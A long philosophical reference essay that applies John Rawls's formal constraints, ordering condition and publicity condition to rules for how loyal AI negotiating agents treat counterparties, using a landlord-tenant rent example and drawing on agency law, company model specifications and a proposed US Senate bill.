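# Rawls's publicity, stability and self-respect conditions applied to loyal AI agents

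## Loyal AI agents and Rawls's conditions on public rules

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or organisation with little supervision. It might book a flight, or argue with a supplier over an invoice. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, and the one on the other side is the *counterparty*. Companies and legislators are now writing rules about how loyal an agent must be to its principal. They have said less about what it owes the counterparty.

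In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed a test for rules of this general kind, though he had constitutions and economies in mind, not software. He held that principles for a shared social life must be publicly known, must keep people's support once everyone lives by them, and must support people's self-respect. A rule that determines whom millions of agents serve, and to whose disadvantage, shapes how strangers deal with one another. Rawls's conditions offer a way to compare such rules beyond adding up who gains what.

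### Agents, principals and loyalty

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), distinguishes chatbots, which return text and wait for the next prompt, from agents, which choose the steps towards a goal the user sets. In its travel example, an agent can search booking sites, compare prices with what the user likes and is willing to pay, and then buy the ticket with stored payment details. Such an agent holds an estimate of the most the user would pay, which a seller would like to know. Some agents run continuously. The "dots" that OpenAI described in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) each have their own computer and work towards a user's goals across any apps the user connects.

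Lawyers had terms for loyal agency long before AI agents existed. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of United States agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent accepts (§1.01). The agent then owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the job (§8.01). Most of the rules that follow from this duty concern the agent's own temptations. For example, an estate agent selling a house may not take a secret commission from the buyer or secretly work for the buyer as well.

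Loyalty in this legal sense determines whose interests the agent advances, but not what the agent may do to other people in the process. Agency law leaves most of that to the law of fraud and other wrongs. The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions (§8.09), and an agent who defrauds a buyer is liable to the buyer even if the principal ordered the fraud (§7.01). A human agent therefore has a personal reason not to wrong others on the principal's behalf.

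Unlike a human agent, a program cannot be sued or lose a licence, so liability has to fall on the user, the provider or the counterparty, and the law on which of them is liable is still unsettled. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that even the main federal bill on consumer agents does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when it acts without authority. The rules that companies train into their agents therefore matter more than a human agent's professional code ever has.

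### What current rules ask of agents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, addresses counterparties fairly directly. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and distinguishes them from parties whose interests count but whose instructions do not. The other side in a negotiation belongs to the second group, whether it is a human or another AI agent (possibly another copy of Claude). Claude should be honest and considerate toward that party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation".

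The document also ranks what Claude should care about. Being ethical, which includes being honest, generally outweighs being helpful to users, so Claude should normally refuse to lie to a landlord for a principal. The ranking assigns weights rather than a strict order. Askell and colleagues concede that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may fall short, and they wrote the document for Anthropic's general-access models, not for every specialised one. Claude's courtesy towards other AI agents is conditional, and it may treat an agent with suspicion once that agent turns out to be adversarial. The document dates from January 2026, and the web edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, still opened with almost the same preface in late November.

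OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version appeared on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old line by line and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

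Faithfulness and harm minimisation together could support a limited kind of loyalty, but "harm" is a looser notion than deceiving a counterparty. A tenant who pays 100 a month more because of a bluff has lost money, but people will disagree about whether a model ought to prevent that sort of harm. Who can change the rule also matters a great deal, because a protection is worth little to a counterparty if the other side's principal can switch it off. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) separated root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override.

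In the Stanford brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues worry instead about an agent that secretly serves the company behind it. They discuss Amazon's shopping agents, which can buy from competing websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect what it recommends. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure would not solve this, because consumers never see the options the agent passed over. They propose treating developers and deployers as fiduciaries, especially in fields such as finance and health care. Like a trustee acting for a beneficiary, a developer or deployer would be legally required to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest.

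Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a similar idea in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 5051. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), AI agents would "act with a duty of loyalty to their user". Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, when it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is not yet law.

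The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Under section 3(g), an agent may not handle a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, that foreseeably harms the user, or that departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records, and show them to the user on request. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

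Each of those duties is owed to the user. The counterparty gets very little protection, though a platform may cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", and the general law against fraud still applies. The bill's purpose explains this imbalance. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes the hope that independent agents could act as a counterweight to the platforms by helping people get past manipulative web design and find the best deals. But the same agent may also deal with a sole trader on the same platform, or with a private seller of a second-hand pram, whose right to honest treatment is harder to disregard than a giant retailer's.

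The word "loyalty" covers two separate questions. The first is whether the agent serves its principal or its maker, which the Stanford brief and the Warner bill answer clearly. The second is how far an agent that serves its principal may act against the counterparty's interests, which a duty of loyalty to the user leaves almost entirely open.

### Three candidate rules

The rest of this reference uses three answers to the question about the counterparty. Their labels are this reference's own, not terms from Rawls, the law or any company.

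- *Unrestricted loyalty*: an agent advances its principal's interests by any means the law does not punish, including misleading the counterparty.
- *Bounded loyalty*: an agent advances only its principal's interests but may not deceive, manipulate or exploit the counterparty.
- *Shared agent*: one agent serves both sides under a rule of fair division.

An example helps to distinguish them. A landlord would let a flat for as little as 1,400 a month, and a tenant would pay up to 1,800. Neither knows the other's limit, and each has an agent to do the bargaining. The landlord knows that the boiler is faulty, but the tenant does not. Any rent between 1,400 and 1,800 leaves both better off than no deal, so the agents are dividing a gain of 400 a month, and whatever one side gains on the rent, the other loses.

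Under unrestricted loyalty, the landlord's agent can falsely claim that the landlord will not go below 1,700. The law rarely punishes this kind of lie. The American Bar Association's rules of conduct forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under the official comment on Rule 4.1, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as such facts. A direct lie about the boiler would be riskier, so a capable agent looks for a true statement that misleads the tenant. It can say "An engineer serviced the heating in March" and omit that the engineer also warned that the boiler was failing. The tenant's agent can likewise mislead the landlord by claiming that the tenant's budget stops at 1,450.

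Bounded loyalty rules out both the invented floor and the sly remark about March, but it leaves plenty of room for hard bargaining. The landlord's agent can open at 1,800, refuse to name the lowest acceptable rent and emphasize the view, and it has no duty to care whether the tenant gets a good price. Silence about the boiler is a harder case because it isn't lying. Bounded loyalty is most naturally read as forbidding this silence as exploitation, since the landlord would be charging for working heating that the tenant has no practical way of checking. Silence about the landlord's lowest rent is different because the tenant knows that the landlord has such a figure and is keeping it private. Some people would draw the line elsewhere, and a company that adopted the rule would have to specify where the line falls. Anthropic's guidance for Claude is close to bounded loyalty, although "considerate"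 may require somewhat more.

With a shared agent there is practically no bargaining. Both sides tell the agent their figures, and it splits the gain equally, which sets the rent at 1,600. The agent also passes on what it knows about the boiler. If the tenant would pay only 1,700 for the flat with the boiler as it stands, the rent falls to 1,550. Human agents sometimes work like this. The *Restatement* lets one agent act for both parties to a deal if both consent, and requires the agent to deal fairly with each (§8.06). But a landlord who reports a floor of 1,600 instead of 1,400 raises the rent from 1,600 to 1,700, so each side still has a reason to lie, but to the agent instead of the other side. A shared agent might also conflict with Warner's draft. An even split costs a user money that a partisan agent could perhaps have won, and if a regulator counted that as foreseeable harm, the user's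 consent would not excuse it.

### The impartial case for partial agents

The usual defence of an agent that cares about only one side appeals to the interests of everyone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave a well-known version in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), which is about the special duties that people seem to owe to their compatriots. He argues that these duties derive from general duties, which everyone owes to everyone. Many general duties are fulfilled badly if each person tries to carry out a small part of them towards all the others. Hospital patients, for example, do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides their attention equally among all the patients. So it makes sense to assign responsibility for particular people to particular agents. The special duty that results is real, but all of its moral force comes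 from the general duty.

Goodin argues that assignment works because people specialise, because they can master the details of only a few cases at a time, and because some processes, such as the adversarial trial, depend on each person having an advocate.

All of this carries over fairly well to AI agents. An agent that knows one tenant's budget, commute and dislike of ground-floor flats will probably serve that tenant better than an agent that tries to serve the whole city. If everyone has such an agent, everyone has help pursuing their interests and no one's interests count for more than anyone else's, so a wholly impartial person can still want agents to be partial.

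If an agent's special duty to the landlord is only a convenient way of meeting general duties to everyone, those general duties include duties to the tenant, and it is hard to see how the special duty could permit cheating the tenant over the boiler. That looks like an argument for bounded loyalty, which would limit how partial the agent may be. A defender of unrestricted loyalty can answer with Goodin's courtroom example, in which advocates press one side only and the system as a whole does better for it. But even in court, an advocate may not lie to the judge, and two agents settling a rent by message lack the court's safeguards of a judge, rules of evidence and an opposing advocate with a right to see documents.

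The reply weakens the case for unrestricted loyalty but doesn't refute it. On Goodin's argument, the right assignment is whichever one works best overall, and someone could still maintain that a world of wily agents, each alert to the others' tricks, works best. Goodin also measures success by how well general duties get done, which allows an arrangement that serves most people very well and a few badly, the kind Rawls built a theory to exclude.

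### Rawls's test

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He called this imagined situation the *original position* (*A Theory of Justice*, §§3–4 and 24; all references are to the revised edition). The people choosing know general facts about economics and psychology, but not whether they are rich or poor, talented or not, or even what they want out of life. Each tries to secure a good share of the things that are useful whatever one's plans, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair, because nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage.

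Rawls argued that the parties in the original position would choose two principles (§§11 and 46). The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties that everyone can have together. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged and attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The first principle takes priority when the two conflict. The principles govern the *basic structure*, meaning a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property and economy, taken as one system (§2). They do not directly govern private bargains, and applying them to a rule for software agents requires an argument.

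A *well-ordered society* is one whose members all accept the same principles of justice, know that the others do, and know that its institutions satisfy them (§§1 and 69). Many societies run smoothly because people misunderstand how they work. Rawls wanted principles that don't depend on such misunderstanding, and three of the conditions in the book express this aim. *Publicity* requires people to judge principles on the assumption that everyone will know them and know that others accept them. *Stability* requires that living under publicly known principles make people want to follow them. *Self-respect* requires institutions to support people's sense that their lives and plans are worth pursuing. In §29 Rawls uses all three to argue that his two principles of justice are a better choice than maximising average welfare.

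The example of the flat shows why conditions like these might matter for agents. Suppose someone has to choose among the three rules with even odds of being the landlord or the tenant, ignoring the boiler. At a rent of 1,600, each side gains 200. At 1,790, the landlord gains 390 and the tenant 10, so the average is still 200. The average is the same at every rent in the range, as long as the deal goes through. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore have no reason, based on the rent alone, to prefer one rule to another.

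Rawls denied that people in the original position could rely on such odds, and had them look to the worst place they might end up in (§26). From there, a gain of 10 is very different from a gain of 200. They would also have to consider the boiler, a loss to the tenant that no division of the 400 takes into account, and what it would be like to rent a flat, year after year, in a place where everyone knows which of the three rules the agents follow.

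## Whether Rawls's conditions apply to rules for agents

Rawls wrote his conditions for principles that govern constitutions, property and whole economies. An agent that negotiates over a flat looks more like a telephone or a hired solicitor, and few people would apply principles of social justice to a telephone. So it is fair to doubt that his conditions apply to the three candidate rules.

### Tools, roles and small dealings

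In §2 of *A Theory of Justice* Rawls warns that his principles may not fit the informal customs of everyday life, and may not settle whether "procedures for making contractual agreements" are fair. A rule about what a landlord's agent may tell a tenant is very nearly such a procedure. Rawls defended the limit at more length in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), which became Lecture VII of *Political Liberalism* (1993). There he starts with the basic structure as a special case and leaves principles for other subjects to be worked out step by step, rather than looking for first principles that apply equally to everything.

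The limit makes sense because nobody could apply the *difference principle*, the part of Rawls's second principle that concerns the least advantaged, to every bargain. A landlord and tenant would have to find the rent that does most for the worst-off people in the country, nearly all of them strangers to both. Anyone who tried to follow such a rule would have little room left for plans of their own.

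*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022), which takes algorithmic collusion as its case, objects that AI researchers who appeal to principles for the basic structure have not based their concerns on anything designed to govern individual actions. It adds that Rawls offered an ideal theory, which is unsuited to regulating present conditions. Both objections apply to agents, because lying about a boiler is an individual act and the housing market in which it happens is not well-ordered.

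Morten Bay's 2023 critique of Rawlsian AI ethics rejects only some uses of Rawls. Bay's main target is the writer Hutan Ashrafian's proposal that an AI agent should draw up a society's social contract because an algorithm has no interests to set aside. Rawls required the people who will live under the terms to agree on them, so Bay concludes that no AI can settle the terms for them, even one designed on Rawlsian principles. Bay accepts a different use, in which people deliberate about the rules and the rules then constrain the AI from outside. Using Rawls to judge unrestricted loyalty, bounded loyalty and the shared agent is of this second kind, since people would choose the rule and the agents would only follow it.

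Bay insists that Rawls's principles concern large groups and long periods, and sets aside systems that act on a short time scale, such as automated trading. If scale and duration matter, they should be measured for the rule an agent follows, not for a single exchange. A three-second exchange about rent would seem to be excluded, but the rule the agent follows in it may stay in force for years and cover millions of exchanges.

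### Rules with society-wide effects

Rawls took the basic structure as his main subject because it affects people's lives so deeply and from birth (§2). That reason could apply beyond his examples, and Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that it already applies to some AI. In Gabriel's account, the basic structure consists of systems in which people and technology interact, and software that recommends parole, scores credit or decides who receives welfare changes how those systems distribute benefits and burdens. Gabriel concludes that principles of justice apply to the software as part of the institution.

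Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for bringing a practice under principles of justice. The first concerns *background justice*, the conditions a society must meet for private agreements to count as free and fair. Many separate deals, each acceptable, can gradually concentrate wealth until some people must take whatever terms the rich offer, so a practice that governs this process needs regulation. The second ground is that the practice has a "profound and pervasive impact" on a person's chances in life.

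A single tenant's agent meets neither condition, but a rule followed by most agents in a country might meet both. Suppose that landlords' agents, by bluffing, raise the average rent by 50 a month. Each tenant then loses 600 a year, and the same habit in other agents may also affect what that tenant earns, pays for insurance and gets for a second-hand car. No single deal looks alarming, but the losses add up in the way that background justice is supposed to prevent. Whether agents will move prices this much is an empirical question. The argument depends only on the claim that if a rule had effects this large, principles of justice would properly apply to it.

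Gabriel is more cautious about AI outside major institutions. Many of these systems, such as search engines, plausibly have profound effects, but Gabriel calls the case based on background justice less clear and the overall extension "somewhat inconclusive". Even on a narrow reading of the basic structure, Gabriel thinks that justice limits the activities around it. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but still held that a just society must organise them so that citizens' political liberties keep their fair value. By the same reasoning, if an agent rule undermined just institutions, a company could not defend it by pointing out that the rule was not itself one of those institutions.

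Bay looks at the provider's position instead. In Bay's view, Microsoft can hardly count as a background institution, but Google can, because its near-monopoly in search gives it a standing close to that of a public utility. This test is workable for search engines but poor for agents. If ten companies each supply a tenth of the agents and all train them to bluff, a tenant faces the same market as under a monopoly. Whether principles of justice apply to the rule depends on how widely agents follow it, and competition between providers might even spread it.

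### The dispute over private law

Legal scholars have argued for decades over a similar question, whether private law belongs to the basic structure. Private law includes contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Like a rule for agents, it sets the terms on which private parties deal with each other, and it also affects how well their lives go. Rawls left contradictory evidence on the question.

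Two neighbouring passages of Lecture VII seem to conflict on whether contract law belongs to the basic structure. In one, Rawls describes a division of labour between the basic structure and the rules that apply directly to individuals in particular transactions, which seems to exclude contract law. In the other, he writes that "this structure" also enforces the law of contract, including the rules on fraud and duress. Kordana and Tabachnick (2005), in *Rawls and Contract Law*, use *narrow* for the reading that excludes contract law and limits the basic structure to constitutional liberties plus taxes and transfers. They defend a *broad* reading, on which the principles of justice cover every social institution that affects people's prospects in life.

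The choice matters because, on the narrow reading, lawmakers could design contract law to create as much wealth as possible and leave fairness to the tax system. Kordana and Tabachnick reply that contract law helps to determine who owns what to begin with, so it is part of how wealth is distributed. The principles are for choosing a complete scheme of laws, and particular rules within it need not resemble them at all. Kordana and Tabachnick therefore do not conclude that each contract must benefit the poor, or that a poorer party should win in court.

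In *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort*, Ripstein (2004) defends the independence of private law. Society owes citizens fair shares of resources, and each citizen is then responsible for what they make of their own life. That second responsibility would mean little if citizens could shift the burdens of their choices onto each other, so they also owe certain duties directly to each other. Ripstein argues that courts can judge a particular transaction on its own terms, without treating it as a means to a better distribution, though public law may still correct the combined effects of many transactions.

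More recent work has moved towards the broad reading. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022), in *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, describe an "overwhelming trend" to accept that private law is part of the basic structure. They are not neutral, having argued for this view themselves in 2005, but the philosophers they cite did come to accept it. Samuel Freeman attributed Rawls's narrower wording to an "infelicitous expression", and Samuel Scheffler called the older view feeble. Both still doubted that the difference principle should be the main principle governing private law.

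Scheffler's reasons, as Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana report them, are closely relevant to agents. He considered a modest requirement that private law merely avoid making the worst-off worse off, but it is difficult to choose the baseline for that comparison. Suppose, using invented figures, that with all other institutions at their best, the least advantaged would score 90 on some index of income and opportunities under unrestricted loyalty, 100 under bounded loyalty and 105 with shared agents. Every rule passes if the baseline is 90. If it is 105, only shared agents pass, and the modest requirement becomes a demand to do the best possible for the worst-off. It is hard to find a principled reason for choosing a baseline in between.

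Scheffler also wondered whether distributive principles might be incomplete, so that private law would need further principles of justice that Rawls never supplied. The boiler case suggests why. If the landlord is a retired cleaner and the tenant a banker, deceiving the tenant may not worsen the distribution of wealth, yet the tenant still has a complaint. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana doubt that the gap exists. They argue that an extra principle for private dealings would either compete with the difference principle or need a strict ranking above it, leaving the poorest worse off. That is a serious objection to separate principles for contracts, but it has less force against a ban on deceit, which would probably do the poorest little harm and might well protect them.

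Zanitelli (2019), in *Rawls and private law*, takes a middle position in which private law belongs to the basic structure and must conform to its principles, but has a secondary role because Rawls gave the task of preventing excessive inequality to other institutions. A widely followed agent rule could have the same status. Legislators would then compare agent rules in combination with other policies. Unrestricted loyalty with generous housing support, for example, might leave poor tenants better off than bounded loyalty without it. Ranking the three rules by the difference principle alone would therefore require specifying the society's other policies.

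Rawls's conditions on principles are easier to apply to agents than the principles themselves. He says at the start of §23 that his formal constraints, including publicity, hold for the choice of all ethical principles, not only principles of justice, so they apply to a rule about honest dealing whether or not it belongs to the basic structure. He makes no such general claim for stability and self-respect, which he uses in §29 to compare conceptions of justice for a whole society, so applying those two conditions to agents depends on the argument from widespread effects.

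### Where agent rules come in the four-stage sequence

People in the original position do not know how far their own society has developed or which techniques it has (§§24 and 29). They cannot choose a rule for AI agents if they don't know whether their society has electricity. Rawls deals with this in §31 by introducing information gradually, over four stages.

At the first stage the parties choose the principles of justice. They then move to an imagined constitutional convention, where they learn general facts about their own society, such as its resources, economic development and political culture, and design a constitution that protects the equal liberties. At the third stage they act as legislators, with the full range of economic and social facts, and judge laws mainly by the second principle. No one knows their own position during these three stages. At the last stage, judges and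 officials apply the rules to cases, citizens follow them, and everyone knows all the facts, including their own position.

Most rules for agents belong at the legislative stage. The constitutional convention might address a few matters, such as whether the police may read the records of a citizen's agent, but a bill like Senator Warner's is ordinary legislation. Rawls's legislator would know how many flats change hands through agents, how often the agents mislead people and how that affects rents, but not whether he or she will be a landlord or a tenant. The last stage, where rules are applied to particular cases, would settle whether "An engineer serviced the heating in March" counts as deceit in a given case.

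A company that writes its own rulebook has no obvious place in this sequence, because it knows its own position, including who its paying customers are. The sensible way to apply the test to documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude is to ask whether a legislator who lacked that knowledge could allow the company's rule.

Moving the choice among the three rules to a later stage may leave it partly unsettled. Rawls concedes in §31 that people can reasonably disagree about whether social and economic policies satisfy the second principle, and that on many such questions justice permits a range of laws. Legislators might therefore be able to exclude one of the rules but have no ground in justice for choosing between the other two.

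### The five formal constraints

Section 23 lists five constraints: principles must be general, universal, public, able to order conflicting claims, and final. Rawls thinks these constraints are reasonable because the purpose of principles is to settle the claims people make on their institutions and on one another. He does not claim to derive the constraints from the meaning of morality.

*Generality* forbids proper names and descriptions rigged to stand in for them. "Every agent shall prefer Amazon's products" fails, and so does "every agent shall prefer the products of the largest online retailer founded in Seattle". All three candidate rules pass, since they refer only to principals and counterparties. The constraint also excludes a user's proposal that everyone's agent be honest except their own, which Rawls calls free-rider egoism, because stating it requires a name or a pronoun.

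*Universality* means that a principle must hold for everyone as a moral person, be understandable to people, and not defeat itself when everyone acts on it. Rawls also rules out a principle that is reasonable to follow only while others follow a different one. Bluffing comes close to breaking this requirement, because "The landlord will not go below 1,700" sways a tenant only if landlords' agents usually tell the truth about such things. But unrestricted loyalty requires agents to use whatever lawful means work, not bluffing in particular. If bluffs stop working, agents can turn to something else, so the rule probably meets the requirement.

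The words "moral person" raise the question of whom the rule binds. Bay treats AI agents as lacking intentions and freedom, but *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without sentience could have what Rawls called the first moral power, the capacity for a sense of justice. On this argument, understanding and applying principles are cognitive tasks, and acting *from* a principle means keeping to it even when a merely strategic citizen would not. The three rules can be assessed without settling this, because the people and companies that decide what their agents will do are moral persons on any view.

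*Finality* makes the whole system of principles the final authority, above law, custom and self-interest. None of the three rules could have that standing. Unrestricted loyalty defers to the criminal law, and Askell and colleagues rank Claude's help to users below its ethics. We would expect this of rules that legislators choose under principles they already have.

### Egoism by delegation

The *ordering* condition raises the most serious problem for loyal agents. It requires a conception of right to rank people's conflicting claims. Rawls uses it to reject general egoism, the view that each person may do whatever they judge most likely to further their own aims. General egoism is logically consistent and contains no proper names, but it fails the ordering condition because it permits both sides of every conflict to pursue their aims, which leaves the result to "force and cunning".

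"Every agent serves its principal" has the same form as general egoism. Under this rule, the landlord's agent is right to seek a rent of 1,790 and the tenant's agent is right to seek 1,410, and there is no way to decide which claim is better. Delegation does not change this, and neither does the generosity of some principals, since a charity's agent and a miser's agent can seek the same flat. General egoism concerns whose aims a person may advance, whether or not those aims are selfish.

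Of the three rules, unrestricted loyalty is the closest to egoism by delegation. Its only limit is the law, and within the law it leaves the outcome to cunning almost by definition. Bounded loyalty removes much of the cunning but doesn't determine which rent is right, so bargaining strength still decides. A shared agent ranks the claims because it has a rule of division.

Rawls adds that general egoism can be read as the *no-agreement point*, what the parties would be stuck with if they failed to agree on anything. Similarly, where legislators and companies impose a duty of loyalty to the user but set no rules about the counterparty, agents are left with something close to unrestricted loyalty, although nobody has argued for it.

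Rawls requires the ranking to rest on relevant facts about people that are independent of their social position and their power to intimidate. One could argue that bargaining produces an ordering, since someone gets the flat at some rent. Rawls considers the same argument for trial by combat, which also produces a winner, and rejects it because people accept principles of justice precisely to avoid settling things by force and cunning. He concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

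A footnote to that sentence discusses a puzzle that the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite published in 1955. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano, and each can hear the other, so they have to divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather have both of them playing at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew therefore has a threat advantage, because he can tolerate the noise better than Luke if they fail to agree. Braithwaite gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17, or about 60 per cent of the total.

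Rawls changes the instruments to show what is wrong with the analysis. If Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, and Luke were a violinist who played sonatas, the same analysis would make it fair for Matthew to drum whenever and as often as he liked. Yet his claim to the evenings would be no stronger than before, since the only change in his position is that Luke's playing doesn't bother him. According to Rawls, the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point for measuring what each side gains, and the original position is meant to supply one.

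The flat can show the same effect. A standard solution to bargaining problems, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured against what that side would have if talks failed. If the landlord will accept no less than 1,400 and the tenant will pay no more than 1,800, the product (*r* − 1,400) × (1,800 − *r*) is largest at a rent *r* of 1,600. Suppose the tenant's old lease is about to end, and failure would mean hotel and storage bills equal to 200 a month when spread over the new tenancy. The tenant's gain from a deal becomes 2,000 − *r*, and the product is largest at 1,700, so the landlord gets another 100 a month because the tenant would be worse off without a deal. Rawls cites the economist Amartya Sen for a similar objection to Nash's solution.

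An agent under unrestricted loyalty has a reason to create such trouble, perhaps by stalling until the old lease runs out. Bounded loyalty would forbid the stalling, at least if exploitation includes deliberately creating someone's need. It less clearly forbids an agent from noticing when the lease ends and refusing to give ground.

The shared agent does no better here than Nash's formula. Facing those bills, the tenant would truthfully report a limit of 2,000, and an even split between 1,400 and 2,000 is again 1,700. An equal division of the gains is only as fair as the two sides' starting positions. To avoid this objection, a shared agent would need a rule about which of a person's troubles may affect the price, and that rule would be much more contentious to write into software than "split the difference".

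### The division of labour between institutions and individuals

The best defence of loyal agents is that Rawls's ordering condition applies to a conception of right as a whole. A single rule within it, such as a rule of loyalty, can be one-sided if other parts rank the conflicting claims. A footballer is told to win, while the rules and the referee keep the game fair. Goodin's argument for assigning special duties has a similar structure.

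Rawls's version of the reply is in Lecture VII. He says that rules for particular transactions must be simple and practical. They cannot demand too much information or require people to bargain with scattered third parties. Other institutions therefore make the corrections that keep the background fair, and individuals are free to pursue their own ends "secure in the knowledge" that these corrections are being made. A tenant can look for a low rent with a clear conscience, and presumably the tenant's agent can too.

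This permission has limits. Rawls counts the rules against fraud and duress among the simple rules that everyone must follow, so the division of labour never allowed people to win by any available means. Scheffler (2006) makes a related point in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought justice should govern personal choices as well as institutions. Scheffler argues that confining principles of justice to institutions does not amount to accommodating an "untrammelled pursuit of selfish interests". The reply therefore suits bounded loyalty better than unrestricted loyalty, though this would not hold if the law of fraud were much stricter about bluffs and misleading truths than it is.

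AI also weakens one of the reasons behind the division. Rawls wanted simple rules partly because people have limited information and negotiation takes time and effort. Agents can consult a great deal of information and negotiate easily, so a rule too complicated for people to follow might be practical for their agents. Complexity is therefore a weaker objection to a rule than it was in 1978, but simplicity still matters because people need to understand the rules they live under, and no agent can see how a million other deals are affecting the distribution of wealth.

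The reply depends on other institutions doing a lot. Rawls says of wages in Lecture VII that no one may hold too much power in the labour market, that employers and employees must be able to bargain on fair terms, and that people must have had fair opportunities beforehand. For the flat, this means something like enough housing or support for a tenant to be able to walk away. Taxes on income and inheritance must then keep breaking up the concentrations of wealth that many small wins produce. Zanitelli adds that prevention matters because wealth can buy political influence, and once the rich have captured the political process, it is hard to repair through laws that must pass through that same process.

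It is harder to correct unfair outcomes through taxes and transfers when agents negotiate, because they act quickly and their conduct is hard to observe. Tax authorities see a landlord's rent once a year and cannot tell whether an agent won that rent by patient argument or by lying. A general transfer to low-income tenants can offset the average loss, but it gives a tenant whom an agent misled no more than one whom an agent treated honestly, and it doesn't get a broken boiler repaired. Gabriel argues more generally that some inequalities must be addressed when a system is designed, because later payments cannot make up for damage to people's standing or self-esteem.

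The permission to pursue one's own ends depends on meeting these demands, and no existing society fully meets them. Where tenants cannot walk away from a deal and taxes do not correct the drift away from fairness, a company cannot justify a hard-bargaining agent by pointing to fairness "elsewhere in the social system". It would have to show that its rule is acceptable under existing institutions, which might require stricter limits on how an agent may use a tenant's desperation than a just society would need.

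## What publicity requires everyone to know

In section 23, Rawls also requires principles to be public. The people choosing them must assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had all agreed to them. Rawls thinks this follows naturally from the idea of a contract, since people can hardly agree to terms that are hidden from them. A company could train its agents on a rule that is general, applies to everyone and ranks conflicting claims, but the rule would still fail this condition if the company kept it secret.

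Universality already requires the parties to consider what happens if everyone follows a principle. But Rawls points out that everyone might follow a principle without this being widely known. Publicity requires the parties to judge principles as "publicly acknowledged and fully effective moral constitutions of social life". Suppose every landlord's agent keeps quiet about faulty boilers, while every tenant believes that agents mention such things. Universality already makes the parties consider the tenants who spend January without heating, and publicity makes them also consider what tenants would do if they knew, such as paying engineers to inspect flats or no longer believing agents about the damp.

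Rawls's publicity condition also requires people to know what others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) calls this mutual knowledge and distinguishes it from general knowledge, where each person knows something but may not know that the others know it. If a tenant has read that the landlord's agent may not lie, but the landlord doesn't know the tenant has read this, the landlord may pay for a survey to prove that the boiler is new, even though the tenant would have taken the agent's word.

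### The three levels of publicity

In *Political Liberalism* (2005, Lecture II, §4), Rawls divides publicity into three levels. At the first level, citizens know the principles, know that others accept them, and know or reasonably believe that the main institutions satisfy them. For agents, this means a tenant knows which rule the landlord's agent follows, knows that their own agent follows it too, and has reasonable grounds for thinking that agents keep to it. Such grounds are hard to get with software, and checking an agent's compliance is a separate problem.

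The second level covers the general beliefs that support the principles, about human nature and how institutions work. Rawls limits these to common sense and uncontroversial science. Legislators who permitted bluffing because it hardly affects average rents would be relying on such a belief, and tenants would have to be able to see the evidence for it. A company's unpublished study of its own agents would not be enough, however careful, because nobody outside the company could dispute it.

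The third level is the full justification of the principles. Rawls doesn't expect many citizens to follow the whole argument, but it must be available to anyone who wants it. If a company tells the public that its agents are honest out of respect for the counterparty, but its real reason is that honest agents attract more customers, it meets the first level but fails the third.

Rawls hoped that a society with full publicity would be free of ideology in Marx's sense, meaning false beliefs that help keep an arrangement going. He later distinguished illusions, in which surface appearances mislead people, from delusions, which are false beliefs people need in order to play their part. Illusions are a danger with agents. A tenant who chats with a friendly assistant on a letting website may take it for a neutral guide even though it works for the landlord. The tenant could know the published rule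 and still not realise that it makes them the counterparty. So a public rule is of little use unless people can also tell whom an agent works for.

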